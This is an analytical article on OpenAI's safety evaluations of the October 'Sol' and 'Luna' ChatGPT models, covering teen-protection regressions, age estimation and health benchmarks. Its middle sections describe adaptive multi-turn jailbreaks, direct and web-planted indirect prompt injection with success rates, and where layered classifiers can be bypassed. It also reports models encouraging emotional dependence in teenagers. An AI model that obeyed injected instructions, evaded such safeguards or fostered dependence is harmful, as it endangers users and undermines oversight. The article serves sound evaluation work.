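| Nonviolent wrongdoing | 0.987 | 0.997 | 0.990 | Neither |
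| Extremism | 0.943 | 0.906 | 0.925 | Neither |
| Hate | 0.965 | 0.982 | 0.965 | Neither |

Self-harm is the most worrying of these, because both models got worse and a bad reply can contribute to a death. OpenAI had recently raised the score in this category, from 0.844 for the first version of GPT-5.5 Instant to 0.937 for an updated version by June.

Sol appears to have done better than Luna, but part of the difference comes from their August baselines. Sol had already declined on gore and sexual content by then, and OpenAI listed both as exceptions to its finding that Sol performed about as well as its predecessor. Matching its August scores in October would therefore still have left Sol behind the June model. Luna started from a higher level, particularly on gore, where its August score was the highest of the six versions OpenAI compared.

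The importance of the gore result is debatable. In his review of the July card for GPT-5.6, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz did not object to gore that a user wants, but he treated gore failures as "more a canary". A developer that can't control something as easy to define as gore may also have trouble with more important rules.

These results don't directly contradict the specific safety claims OpenAI made at launch. Neither model regressed on violent wrongdoing, the category closest to the claim about violent misuse. But it is too broad to say that the October models are safer than GPT-5.6. The self-harm result also fits poorly with the claim about conversation history, since spotting risk in earlier messages should help most when a user is in distress.

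### Results for users under 18

OpenAI holds its models to stricter rules when it believes that a user is a teenager. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to the document that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI applies these principles through lower thresholds for sexual content, emotional reliance, eating disorders and age-restricted goods. It also trains the models not to encourage teenagers to take up dangerous challenges, present themselves to teenagers as a substitute for real relationships or take part in romantic roleplay with them, so a romantic scene that passes the test for adults can fail the test for teenagers.

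OpenAI first published separate scores for these rules in August. In October both models regressed in three of the six categories, and Luna in a fourth:

| Category | Sol, August | Sol, October | Luna, August | Luna, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 0.921 | 0.770 | 0.927 | 0.734 |
| Sexual content | 0.971 | Lower | 0.984 | 0.904 |
| Age-restricted goods and dangerous activities | 0.865 | Lower | 0.857 | Lower |
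| Gore | 0.872 | No regression | 0.867 | Lower |
| Eating disorders | 0.808 | No regression | 0.810 | No regression |
| Self-harm | 0.987 | No regression | 0.977 | No regression |

The test of emotional reliance checks for replies that encourage unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT or attachment to it, as OpenAI explained when it introduced an adult version in October 2025. On the teenage version, Sol's failure rate rose from 7.9% to 23.0% and Luna's from 7.3% to 26.6%. Luna is the model that teenagers get if they don't pay for a higher plan.

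Chance might explain a drop of this size. In the August card, OpenAI described gains for teenagers on age-restricted goods, where Sol's score had risen from 0.725 to 0.865, but also wrote that it had observed no statistically significant differences from GPT-5.5. If the test can't distinguish a 14-point gain from chance, a 15-point loss is uncertain too.

The drop in the emotional reliance score is harder to attribute to chance. The three versions of GPT-5.5 Instant and the two August models all scored between 0.921 and 0.944, so 0.770 is far below the earlier range. If the test contains at least 100 independent prompts, chance alone would produce a difference as large as Sol's less than 1% of the time; Luna's drop was even larger.

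The August scores for these three results match the August card to three decimal places. A fresh run would probably have changed at least one of them slightly, so OpenAI may have reused its old results. That would be reasonable if the prompts, the policies and the grader had stayed the same. If OpenAI had made the grader stricter in the meantime, the October models would look worse than they are.

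On the teenage test, the August models scored about 0.81 on eating disorders, up from 0.635 for the June model. The October models did not regress on eating disorders or self-harm, although they did regress on self-harm in the adult test. The extra training for teenagers may have prevented a regression on self-harm there, but the two tests use different prompts, so the adult result doesn't show how the models would have done on the teenage prompts without it.

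The October models lost at least some of the August gain on age-restricted goods. Luna scored lower on sexual content than any other version from May onwards, but slightly above the original GPT-5.5 Instant's 0.888.

### Requests with images

A user can divide a harmful request between words and a picture, for example by uploading a photo of an extremist symbol and asking for a slogan to go with it. Each part may look harmless without the other. OpenAI's vision test gives the model such combinations and scores the replies in the same way as the text test, in four categories:

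| Category | GPT-5.5 Instant, June | Sol, August | Luna, August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.992 | 0.986 | 0.984 |
| Extremism | 0.982 | 0.950 | 0.930 |
| Self-harm | 0.938 | 0.923 | 0.909 |
| Erotic content | 1.000 | 0.986 | 0.994 |

Every August score was lower than the June model's, but OpenAI found no statistically significant difference for Sol. For Luna, it reported a minor regression on extremism, with low statistical significance. Small drops in all four categories are somewhat stronger evidence of a real decline than a drop in one, even if none is significant on its own. OpenAI repeated the vision test for the October card. An October model that only matched the August scores would still score slightly below the model that people used in June.

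### OpenAI's explanations

OpenAI gave several reasons to interpret the October regressions cautiously. One is that the grader flags harmless nicknames. This could matter most for emotional reliance, where a grader that checks for signs of attachment might flag a response for calling a 14-year-old "champ" while helping with math.

For Sol's true failure rate to be no higher than in August, about two-thirds of its October failures would have to be false alarms. For Luna, the share would have to be almost three-quarters. If the grader also raised false alarms in August, both shares would have to be even higher.

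If OpenAI used the same oversensitive grader in both tests, the grader can explain the drop only if the October models used nicknames more often. Nicknames may be harmless in a maths lesson, but they are less clearly harmless when a lonely teenager talks to ChatGPT every night, because a pet name can help make a chatbot feel like a friend. OpenAI could test its explanation by having people check a random sample of the failed replies from both months and publishing the share that were false alarms.

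For adults, OpenAI judged the violations to be borderline. This is plausible, because a pass-or-fail score can drop sharply when many replies move from just inside a rule to just outside it. But outsiders can't verify how severe the violations were. The explanation is also more reassuring for sexual content than for self-harm, because a slightly too explicit love scene probably does an adult little harm, while the effect of a borderline reply about self-harm depends heavily on the reader's state.

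Borderline violations may also be the ones that later safeguards miss. In August OpenAI said it had an additional protection outside the model to stop graphic erotic content from reaching users. A filter built for graphic material could easily let a borderline passage through. OpenAI can reasonably argue that most failures were mild or that the worst replies would be blocked, but blocking the worst replies does little to stop the mild failures.

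OpenAI is right that the prompts do not reflect ordinary use, so the results don't show that Luna encourages dependence in a quarter of its chats with teenagers. But this doesn't explain why the October models did worse than the August models on the same kind of difficult conversation.

Even rare kinds of conversation happen many times in a product of this size. If 10,000 teenagers a week had a conversation with Sol as difficult as those in the emotional reliance test, the rise in the failure rate would mean about 1,500 more bad replies a week.

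Data on ordinary use would help more than either side's reasoning. OpenAI's July card for GPT-5.6 had a section on simulating deployment to forecast changes in disallowed content. Mowshowitz found this more useful than difficult prompts for most categories because he cared more about typical behaviour. The October card's chapter on safe completions has no separate page for such a forecast.

### Fewer needless refusals

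OpenAI also reported that the October models make fewer needless refusals. This benefits teenagers as well as adults, because a 15-year-old who can't get a factual answer about contraception may find a worse answer elsewhere.

The gain and the regressions might have the same cause. Suppose an old model receives 100 legitimate but uncomfortable requests and 100 that call for a limited reply. It refuses 20 of the first group and goes too far on 5 of the second. A new model refuses only 10 of the first group but goes too far on 9 of the second. The new model may be no better at telling the groups apart, and its developer may simply have made it more willing to answer both.

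Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how common each kind of request is and how much harm each mistake does. Legitimate questions about sex, medicine and violence are probably far more common than dangerous ones, so even a small cut in needless refusals could help many people. For sexual content between adults, a developer might reasonably accept a few more violations in return, but the same trade is harder to defend for self-harm.

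Greater willingness to answer is a plausible cause of Luna's regressions on gore and sexual content, where a refusal would usually have passed the test. It is a poor explanation for the regression on emotional reliance, because handling those conversations badly has little to do with how often the model refuses. If a teenager writes that ChatGPT is their only friend, the model shouldn't refuse to respond. It should reply warmly, avoid claiming feelings for the user and encourage them to talk to people they trust.

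### The teen classifier and how ChatGPT estimates age

OpenAI's remaining explanation is that the tests ran without a ChatGPT classifier that blocks some of the content for teenagers. Such a classifier can check a reply for graphic violence or sexual material. It is probably less effective against emotional reliance, which often depends on tone and on what the user wrote days earlier, so a reply can encourage it even if no single sentence looks wrong.

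Even where the classifier works well, it may not narrow the relative gap between August and October. Suppose it catches 90% of Luna's failures on sexual content in both months. Failures that reach the user would fall to 0.16% of the test prompts in August and 0.96% in October, which is still six times as many. To bring the October rate down to 1.6%, the August model's rate without the classifier, it would have to catch five out of six failures.

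The classifier also helps only if ChatGPT knows that it may be dealing with a teenager. Some young users give their real date of birth when they register, and ChatGPT then applies the teenage settings automatically. For other accounts, OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would use a machine learning model to estimate whether the user is under 18. According to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, the estimate draws on:

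- the age of the account
- the times of day when the person uses it
- patterns of use
- the topics of the conversations
- the age that the user has stated.

If the model estimates that a user is under 18, ChatGPT moves the account to a more restricted version, with extra protections around sex, violence and other sensitive subjects. The model will sometimes mistake adults for minors. Gulf News' *ChatGPT will now guess your age to protect teens from sensitive content* reports that these adults can regain full access by sending a selfie to Persona, an identity verification company. Teenagers whom the model mistakes for adults already have full access, so they don't have the same reason to correct the error.

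On 18 August OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of settings, classifiers and interface features for accounts it knows or suspects belong to someone aged 13 to 17. The Institute, part of the American nonprofit Common Sense Media, tested the product with more than 4,000 prompts. Some testers used accounts registered to adults but wrote as young teenagers would. They sent about 1,000 such prompts over a week, mentioning puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework (Fowler, 2026, *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*). ChatGPT never switched the accounts to the teenage version, even after the testers repeatedly wrote that they were 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it in a reply.

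This is fairly strong evidence that the age estimate can miss obvious cases for at least a week. It doesn't show how often ChatGPT misses real teenagers, whose accounts may have months of history to base an estimate on. The Institute published its results on 7 October, so it had tested the older chat models. But the age estimate comes from a separate system, so replacing the chat models would not in itself improve it.

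The card's under-18 tests measure how well a model follows the stricter rules for teenagers. If ChatGPT classifies a 13-year-old with an adult-registered account as an adult, it has no basis for applying those rules, and the child's actual protection may be closer to the adult results.

The Institute's findings were mixed for accounts that ChatGPT did recognise as teenage. ChatGPT refused sexual roleplay, and after the launch it more often encouraged teenagers to talk to a trusted adult. But among prompts that clinical reviewers thought called for a crisis resource, the share of replies that named a hotline fell from 33% to 23%, and the share that recommended a specific medical or mental health professional fell from 68% to 58%. In conversations about friendship, the new version did no better than the old one. When a tester wrote that friends thought she talked to ChatGPT too much, it replied,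 "You don't have to stop talking to me."

These comparisons can't isolate the effect of the teenage settings. The Institute ran its first round in July and early August and its second after 18 August. OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant with the August models on 6 August, so the new models may have caused some of the decline. Whatever the cause, the results make it hard to assume that the protections around the model will compensate for a less careful model. The Institute also receives funding from industry, including the makers of some products it evaluates, although it says it has full editorial independence.

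OpenAI kept making changes after the launch. Its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 26 October for GPT-6.1 Terra, again includes tests with difficult prompts, users under 18 and images. Its *Deployment safety* page lists a further update to GPT-6 Luna on 29 October, and OpenAI posted about new protections for teenagers on 30 October. The scores above describe the models as released on 7 and 8 October, and teenagers may have had better protection since then.

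### Whether the faster design caused the regressions

The drop in scores is consistent with a model that starts to answer before it has thought enough, but tuning for everyday conversation is another likely cause. A warmer, more personal style could produce more nicknames and replies that encourage attachment, no matter how long the model reasons first. That style seems the most likely explanation for the results on emotional reliance.

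OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, a larger model, had improved on unsafe requests, needless refusals and the limits for users under 18. The methods behind GPT-6 therefore don't necessarily make a model worse in these areas. But Astra differs from the October models in size, purpose and how it answers, so this comparison can't show whether early answering caused the difference in results.

The timing of the reasoning might matter more for self-harm prompts. If a user writes about suicide and later asks about a painkiller dose, a model that answers before it connects the two messages has already given the information. To find out how often this happens, OpenAI could run the October models on the same prompts with early answering switched on and off, at both Instant and Extra High. If the scores barely changed, the cause would have to be elsewhere in the training.

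## Attempts to bypass safeguards, and cyber and biological misuse

OpenAI also tests its models against people who keep seeking dangerous help from ChatGPT after it refuses. In these tests, the October models did better than GPT-5.6 Sol. The evidence that they protect better against particular kinds of misuse is fairly good for biology but weak for cyberattacks and violence.

### Fixed prompts and adaptive attackers

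The simplest jailbreak test is a fixed list of prompts. Every model faces the same attacks, so scores can be compared directly, and a developer can easily repeat the test after each change. But training a model on similar prompts may raise its score without making it harder to fool with a new approach. Fixed prompts also can't be adapted when the model refuses.

OpenAI's July card for GPT-5.6 describes a test with adaptive attackers, which read each reply before choosing their next message, as a persistent person would. They can "probe, adapt, and escalate over the course of a conversation". Their strategies come from internal red-teaming, in which a company attacks its own system to find weaknesses. A grader then judges whether the model's replies gave meaningful help towards harm. The test therefore covers the kinds of attack that OpenAI already knew about, and an outsider might find others.

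OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections on static and multi-turn jailbreaks. For the October models, 鲍's *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports the multi-turn result. It states generally that resistance to jailbreaks improved but gives no separate score for single-message attacks. A model that resists jailbreaks better over a whole conversation probably also does better against single messages, but the size of any gain is unclear.

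### What an attacker's budget measures

An attacker's budget is the amount of effort that a test allows, such as the number of attempts. OpenAI reports a "worst-case defender success rate", and at a high budget the model has to withstand every jailbreak scenario. Small weaknesses therefore matter more as the budget grows. If attempts were independent, the chance of resisting all of them would be:

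*(chance of resisting one attempt)ⁿ, where n is the number of attempts*

| Chance of resisting one attempt | All of 10 attempts | All of 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 82% | 13% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Real attempts aren't independent, so an attacker will do better than the table's figures if it learns from its failures, and worse if it keeps repeating a failed approach.

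The grader has to be reliable too. If it wrongly flags one harmless reply in 500, a model that never gives harmful help will still be scored as failing about 18% of the time at a budget of 100 attempts. Scores at high budgets also vary more by chance, as OpenAI warned. In a simple design, 1,000 attempts give 1,000 separate results at a budget of one, but only ten at a budget of 100.

OpenAI was still changing the test when it published the GPT-5.6 results, which it called "directional rather than definitive".

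### The multi-turn results

OpenAI reports that both October models resisted more attacks than GPT-5.6 Sol at every budget it tested. The comparison is demanding for Luna, because Luna is the small model of its generation and GPT-5.6 Sol was the flagship of the previous one. OpenAI found that the August models, by contrast, performed about as well on this test as their recent predecessors.

A lead at every budget is more convincing than a lead at one, but less convincing than leads on several separate tests, because OpenAI may have calculated the scores for different budgets from many of the same attempts.

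The most likely cause is a change in training. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes new training techniques for resisting jailbreaks, including over longer interactions. OpenAI trained the September models with methods similar to Astra's, and, according to 鲍, the October models keep Astra's safety improvements.

Both October models, however, scored slightly below the September models of the same name, although OpenAI's 95% confidence intervals broadly overlap. A 95% confidence interval is a range around a score that allows for chance. If OpenAI repeated the test many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the model's true success rate.

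Overlapping intervals don't prove that two models are equally good. In this invented example, each score has a margin of error of 4 percentage points:

| September score | October score | Drop | 95% interval for the drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86% (82 to 90) | 80% (76 to 84) | 6 points | 0.3 to 11.7 points |
| 86% (82 to 90) | 83% (79 to 87) | 3 points | −2.7 to 8.7 points |

The two models' intervals overlap in both rows, but only the first drop is statistically significant. A drop is significant if it exceeds the margin of error for the difference, about 5.7 points, but the intervals overlap unless the scores are more than 8 points apart.

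OpenAI's result is closer to the second row, where the overlap is broad. Such a result is compatible with no decline, but also with a decline of almost 9 points. Both Sol and Luna scored lower, but that is only slight further evidence of a decline, because it would happen about one time in four even if nothing had changed.

Answering early may have made the model slightly less safe, but chance or the tuning for everyday conversation could also explain this drop. A large loss of safety looks unlikely, at least at the effort setting OpenAI used, which may have been the lowest.

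This test should catch early mistakes, unlike the accuracy tests in the research on interleaved reasoning. A grader that reads the whole visible reply should count a dangerous step as a failure even if the model then stops.

### Prompt injection

OpenAI uses "prompt injection" for two kinds of attack. In a direct attack, the user tries to make the model ignore instructions that take priority over the user's own, such as those of the company whose app they are using. In an indirect attack, a third party plants the instructions, for example in a web page. 鲍 gives these results:

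| Attack | Sol resisted | Luna resisted | Successful attacks per 10,000, Sol | Successful attacks per 10,000, Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 99.99% | 99.79% | 1 | 21 |
| Indirect | 97.13% | 95.80% | 287 | 420 |

The attacker was GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to find new attacks by playing against a defending model. When OpenAI added this test to its GPT-5.6 card in August, GPT-Red could control only one message in each attack, and the score was an average over all attempts. An average score usually looks better than a worst-case score for the same model. At the October rates, an attacker making independent attempts of the same quality would have an even chance of at least one success after about 24 indirect attacks on Sol or 16 on Luna. Ordinary users face a much lower risk, because most web pages contain no attack and GPT-Red is OpenAI's strongest automated attacker.

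OpenAI also used GPT-Red in training to teach its models to resist malicious instructions. A different attacker might therefore succeed more often against the October models than GPT-Red did in testing.

GPT-5.6 Sol's scores in July varied with the attack. It scored 1.000 against known attacks through connectors, which link ChatGPT to outside services, but 0.910 against stronger attacks through search and function calls. Neither score can serve as a baseline for October because both come from a different test. OpenAI doesn't give GPT-5.6's results against GPT-Red, so the October scores show strong resistance but not how much resistance improved. Injected instructions might also reach a form or tool that ChatGPT generates, which needs its own safeguards.

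### Ratings under the Preparedness Framework

OpenAI rates both October models High for biological and chemical risk and for cybersecurity. It rates them below High for AI self-improvement, a model's ability to speed up AI development. GPT-5.6 had the same ratings. A High rating describes what a model could do if misused, not how dangerous ChatGPT is with its safeguards in place.

In biology, High means that a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known severe threat. OpenAI considers practical laboratory skill one of the main obstacles for novices, and it uses four tests of troubleshooting and related knowledge to measure how much a model could help them. Both August models exceeded OpenAI's indicative thresholds on three of the four. The next level, Critical, covers models that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat or could complete the full engineering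 cycle without human intervention. Neither August model exceeded the threshold on either of the two tests that OpenAI counted for that level.

GPT-6 Astra has a higher cybersecurity rating than the October models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that a suitably equipped Astra can find new security flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, with no human directing the individual steps. This ability made it the first OpenAI model to be rated Critical. News about Astra's hacking ability is therefore a poor guide to what Sol or Luna can do in the Chat tab.

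OpenAI also gives Sol and Luna the same High rating, although their scores on tests of cyber capability differ widely. 鲍 reports that Sol scored 82.62% on ExploitBench and Luna scored 44.66%. On SEC-Bench Pro, they scored 68.85% and 48.50%. A successful jailbreak of Sol would therefore probably be more useful to a skilled attacker.

### The safeguards

OpenAI kept the safeguards that it had introduced for GPT-5.6. They work in layers, so someone who gets past one may still run into another:

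| Safeguard | What it does | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training | Teaches the model to withhold dangerous help | Improvements from GPT-6 Astra, with updated data for October |
| Activation classifiers | Monitor the model's internal activity on sensitive subjects and can stop an answer partway through | GPT-5.6 |
| Output scanning | Checks certain conversations and blocks unsafe replies in real time | GPT-5.6 |
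| Detection across conversations | Looks for patterns of misuse that no single exchange reveals | GPT-5.6 |
| Trusted access | Reserves the most sensitive cyber and biological capabilities for trusted defenders | GPT-5.6 |

The updated data covers cyber, biological and violent misuse. OpenAI also trained the October models to use conversation history better, and the multi-turn jailbreak result is consistent with that aim.

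Luna may have fewer layers of protection than Sol. When OpenAI introduced activation classifiers in July, it listed them for Sol and the mid-range model Terra, but not for Luna. If that is still true, Luna, the model most people use, lacks one of Sol's protections. OpenAI adapts its safeguards to each model's abilities, and Luna's lower cyber scores are a reason to give it lighter protection against hacking, but not in biology, where the August versions of Sol and Luna exceeded the same number of thresholds.

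Account-level safeguards matter because a determined attacker can keep trying. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) lists stronger protection against repeated misuse among that model's safeguards. For Astra, OpenAI went further and trained the model to refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk. It also began monitoring Astra's tool use for signs that the model itself was misbehaving. 鲍's account of the October models mentions neither measure, so it is unsafe to assume that Sol and Luna have them.

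Starting an answer earlier makes little difference to detection across conversations, which can work after a reply has ended. It matters more for a classifier that stops an answer partway through, because the classifier can't undo what the user has already read. Such a classifier protects well only if it detects the danger early or if ChatGPT holds the text back until the check is complete.

OpenAI reported in July that GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. Because the safeguards could also hinder legitimate users, OpenAI let people retry a blocked request on a less capable model. The increase in blocked activity came with GPT-5.6, so it isn't evidence that GPT-6 protects better than GPT-5.6.

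### Whether protection against misuse improved

The clearest gain is in biology. 鲍 reports two scores for how safely Sol handled biological and chemical requests. One test used prompts about severe threats, and the other used dual-use prompts, which ask for knowledge that serves both legitimate research and harm:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Sol | Change in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe threats | 0.954 | 0.980 | From 4.6% to 2.0% |
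| Dual-use requests | 0.945 | 0.971 | From 5.5% to 2.9% |

If the scores are shares of acceptable replies, Sol's failures fell by more than half on severe threats and by almost half on dual-use requests. Luna improved as well. Chance would be unlikely to explain either of Sol's gains if each test used 500 independent prompts, but it could easily explain either if each used 100.

The dual-use result is harder to interpret, because a model could raise its score by refusing more questions from biology students and researchers, whom a dual-use policy should allow it to help. OpenAI reported fewer needless refusals overall, which counts against this explanation. But most ChatGPT conversations have nothing to do with biology, so the overall figure could improve even if the model refused more legitimate biology questions. A separate count of those refusals would show whether they increased.

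For cybersecurity, the published scores don't show better protection. Sol and Luna scored about the same as GPT-5.6, both in realistic chats and in synthetic tasks where the model acts as an agent. Even with equal scores, a more capable model can pose a greater risk. For example, if two models each give improper help with 3 requests in 100, but the older model's code usually fails and the newer model's code usually works, the newer one does more harm.

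Both models now resist jailbreaks better. OpenAI could reasonably cite this in defence of its cyber claim, since someone planning an attack may well try to get around a refusal. But the multi-turn score combines different kinds of harm, so it doesn't show how much of the gain applies to hacking. People who ask for cyber help without a jailbreak appear to be about as likely to get it as before.

The evidence on violence is even weaker. Neither October model regressed on OpenAI's difficult prompts about violent wrongdoing, but that doesn't show that either improved. Earlier chat models had made most of the progress on this test, with scores rising from 0.901 for GPT-5.3 Instant to 0.967 for the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant.

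OpenAI's claim may also cover the protections around the models. But OpenAI carried those over from GPT-5.6, so a better result for ChatGPT as a whole would have to come mainly from the models' training.

### Outside tests

All the October scores above come from OpenAI. No outside safety test of these two models appears to have been published, although private testing may have taken place. Outside groups helped test other OpenAI models. External testers looked for gaps in GPT-5.6's safeguards before its July release, and the Astra card includes evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI. The Astra evaluations that carry these groups' names cover alignment and how easily people can monitor the model's reasoning, not jailbreaks in the Chat tab.

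The GPT-5.6 work is still relevant to the safeguards that OpenAI reused. Besides using human testers, OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours (about 80 years) on one A100 AI chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests. A classifier that withstood this search is probably hard to bypass, but it may perform differently when monitoring a new model that writes its answers in a different order.

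An outside team could test the October models through ChatGPT, using the same adaptive attacker and budget for Sol and Luna. This would measure the protection that users encounter, including the classifiers. It would be less useful for checking OpenAI's jailbreak scores, because the team often couldn't tell whether the model had refused or a classifier had blocked the reply.

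## Health and mental-health tests

Most people who ask ChatGPT about a worrying symptom, or tell it that they feel hopeless, need accurate information and sometimes encouragement to see a doctor or call a crisis line. They are not trying to get around its safeguards, and a reply can follow every rule and still fail to help them. OpenAI lists three health and mental-health tests for the October models. In HealthBench and MentalHealthBench, replies are scored on whether they give good advice. The third test uses conversations with simulated users in distress to check whether the model's replies violate OpenAI's policies.

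OpenAI had already run HealthBench and the simulated conversations on the August models. Those results are the baseline for the October models, but they can't show whether the newer models did better or worse.

### HealthBench

According to The Decoder, 262 doctors from 60 countries helped OpenAI create HealthBench. It contains 5,000 realistic medical scenarios in 26 specialties, with 48,000 scoring criteria. A GPT model grades the replies. OpenAI says the doctors' criteria cover accuracy, safety, communication, completeness, awareness of context and whether the reply sends people to medical care when they need it.

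Each criterion is worth a number of points, which is negative for harmful advice. Suppose a parent asks about a six-week-old baby with a temperature of 38.5°C, and two models meet these invented criteria:

| Criterion | Points | First reply | Second reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises urgent medical assessment | +10 | Yes | Yes |
| Explains why fever is more serious at this age | +5 | No | No |
| Asks about feeding and breathing | +3 | Yes | Yes |
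| Suggests waiting a day | −8 | No | Yes |
| **Score** | 18 possible | 13 (72%) | 5 (28%) |

A model that starts answering before it has considered a feverish baby's age might write that most fevers pass within a day. HealthBench can penalise that mistake even if the model corrects it two sentences later, but only if a doctor wrote a criterion for it.

OpenAI reported four versions of the test in August. HealthBench Hard uses difficult cases, HealthBench Consensus uses criteria on which doctors agreed, and HealthBench Professional covers clinicians' own uses. The scores run up to 100, and those in brackets are before an adjustment for length:

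| Test | GPT-5.5 Instant | Sol, August | Luna, August |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 51.4 (50.9) | 55.0 (52.1) | 53.3 (50.7) |
| HealthBench Hard | 22.9 (21.3) | 31.4 (27.1) | 28.7 (24.9) |
| HealthBench Consensus | 94.7 (94.6) | 95.5 (95.3) | 94.8 (94.6) |
| HealthBench Professional | 38.4 (40.7) | 54.0 (56.6) | 44.1 (46.8) |

OpenAI adjusts scores for length because a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion, so a developer could raise a model's score just by making its answers wordier. The score of a 2,000-character reply doesn't change. On the main test, the adjustment subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters above that length and adds 2.99 for every 500 below it.

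The adjustment accounts for much of the August improvement. Sol gained 3.6 points on the main test, but only 1.2 of them came from meeting more criteria. Luna gained 1.9 points although its unadjusted score fell slightly, from 50.9 to 50.7. OpenAI's statement that Luna improved on every version is therefore true only of the adjusted scores. Luna's answers contained about as much useful medical content as GPT-5.5 Instant's in 18% less text. This helps readers, but it is not better medical judgement.

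OpenAI did not say which of these gains were statistically significant. If scores for single conversations typically vary by about 30 points around their average, two equally good models would differ by more than 1.2 points about one time in 20. Sol's unadjusted gain on the main test is about 1.2 points. Its gains on the Hard and Professional versions are much larger and unlikely to be due to chance.

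The same caution applies to the October scores. OpenAI trained the October models to avoid filler, so their adjusted scores could rise even if the quality of the advice didn't change. Intelligent UI also complicates the comparison, because the number of characters in an interactive chart may have little to do with how much the user has to read.

### OpenAI's correction of the Astra scores

On 22 September, OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's misconfigured HealthBench results, 19 days after the wrong values appeared in the card. The change log entry doesn't give the old values, the direction of the error or the setting that caused it.

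According to the August figures, if OpenAI had forgotten the length adjustment for Sol, the model would have scored 52.1 instead of 55.0 on the main test and lost most of its lead over GPT-5.5 Instant. On the Professional version, the same omission would have raised Sol's score by 2.6 points. Nothing suggests that this error affected Astra, but errors of this size are as large as many of the differences between one model and the next.

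OpenAI found, corrected and recorded the mistake, as a careful developer should. It added the appendix on the September versions of Sol and Luna to the same card on the same day, so it may have noticed the mistake while running the test on the new models. Outsiders are less likely to catch a similar error in the October scores, because running HealthBench through the API would test the September version of Sol.

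### MentalHealthBench

A good overall HealthBench score can hide poor performance in one specialty. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) addresses this by taking the mental-health conversations from HealthBench, having clinicians review them and using graders from more than one company. OpenAI instead built a new test.

OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) argues that most earlier evaluations focused on emergencies and used broad criteria set in advance, so they revealed little about more common conversations, such as those about stress at work, a difficult relationship or how to support a friend. More than 80 licensed mental-health experts helped develop MentalHealthBench, which OpenAI has made public.

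The most detailed figures come from DoNews' *OpenAI发布心理健康对话基准MentalHealthBench* (2026), a brief that the site labels as machine-generated. According to the brief, MentalHealthBench has 1,215 synthetic conversations in 19 languages and 5,262 weighted criteria. The conversations include non-acute, high-risk and emergency situations, and the invented users include teenagers, adults and caregivers.

If those counts are right, each conversation has about four criteria, less than half as many as in HealthBench, so a single marking error affects a conversation's score more. An even split between languages would leave about 64 conversations in each, enough to detect only a large difference between two models in a single language such as Portuguese.

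The test can detect unhelpful answers that a policy check would miss. For example, if a woman asks how to help a brother who has stopped leaving the house, a model that tells her to "encourage him to seek professional support" breaks no rule but does not help her much. A criterion could require the model to suggest something she can do this week, or to ask whether he has talked about dying.

OpenAI published MentalHealthBench on 23 September, one day after it released the September models. Neither the August card nor the original Astra card has a section on it, so comparing results with the August models requires running the older models on the new test. OpenAI wrote the test while developing GPT-6 and could have tuned the October models towards the same criteria. That wouldn't necessarily be bad for users, but it would make a high score weaker evidence of how the models handle situations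 the experts did not think of.

### Simulated users in distress

In the tests with difficult prompts, the model receives a finished conversation and writes one reply. In the simulated conversations, a program plays the user and responds to whatever the model writes. A typical case might develop like this:

1. The simulated user writes that they have slept two hours a night all week and have never felt better.
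2. The model suggests rest, and the user calls it as timid as their family.
3. The user describes a plan to put all their savings into an invention and asks for help with the bank transfer.
4. The model either helps, which feeds the apparent mania, or holds its position without lecturing.
5. A grader checks every reply against OpenAI's policies.

In this test, the model's earlier replies affect the rest of the conversation. If it shares the user's excitement in step 2 instead of suggesting rest, the user can insist in step 3 that it stand by that reply. The test covers self-harm, emotional reliance and mental health. OpenAI introduced the mental health category in October 2025 for signs of delusions, psychosis or mania.

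The score is the share of the model's messages that comply with policy, so it can be higher than the share of conversations without a violation. If 95% of replies comply and failures are independent, only about 60% of conversations with ten replies are free of violations. Failures probably cluster, because a model that goes along with a delusion once tends to do so again. Fewer conversations would then contain violations, but those that did would contain more of them on average.

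OpenAI found in August that Sol performed about as well as the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant, except on self-harm, where it did worse by a statistically significant margin. When OpenAI tried the model with real users, it saw no increase in undesirable responses in any of the three areas. It said it would investigate why the two results differed.

Both results could be right. The simulated users are deliberately difficult, so a model can get worse with them while doing as well as before in typical conversations. A live test can also miss a rare problem. If harmful replies rose from 1 to 1.5 in 10,000 conversations, OpenAI would need about 800,000 conversations with each model for an 80% chance of detecting the change. ChatGPT has more than enough users for that, but OpenAI did not give the size of its live test.

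Because Sol regressed in August, an October version that only matched the August one in these conversations would still be worse on self-harm than the model people used in June. Both October models also scored lower than the August models on the fixed self-harm prompts. Sol has therefore declined on a self-harm test in two releases in a row, though not on the same test, which makes the live monitoring that OpenAI promised in August more important.

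### Noticing risk from the conversation's history

OpenAI claims that the October models make better use of conversation history, which is hardest to do when the user never mentions suicide. For example, a man might mention that he has lost his job, say an hour later that he has found a new home for his dog, and then ask for help with a loving letter to his sister. Each message is ordinary, but together they might indicate that he is preparing for suicide.

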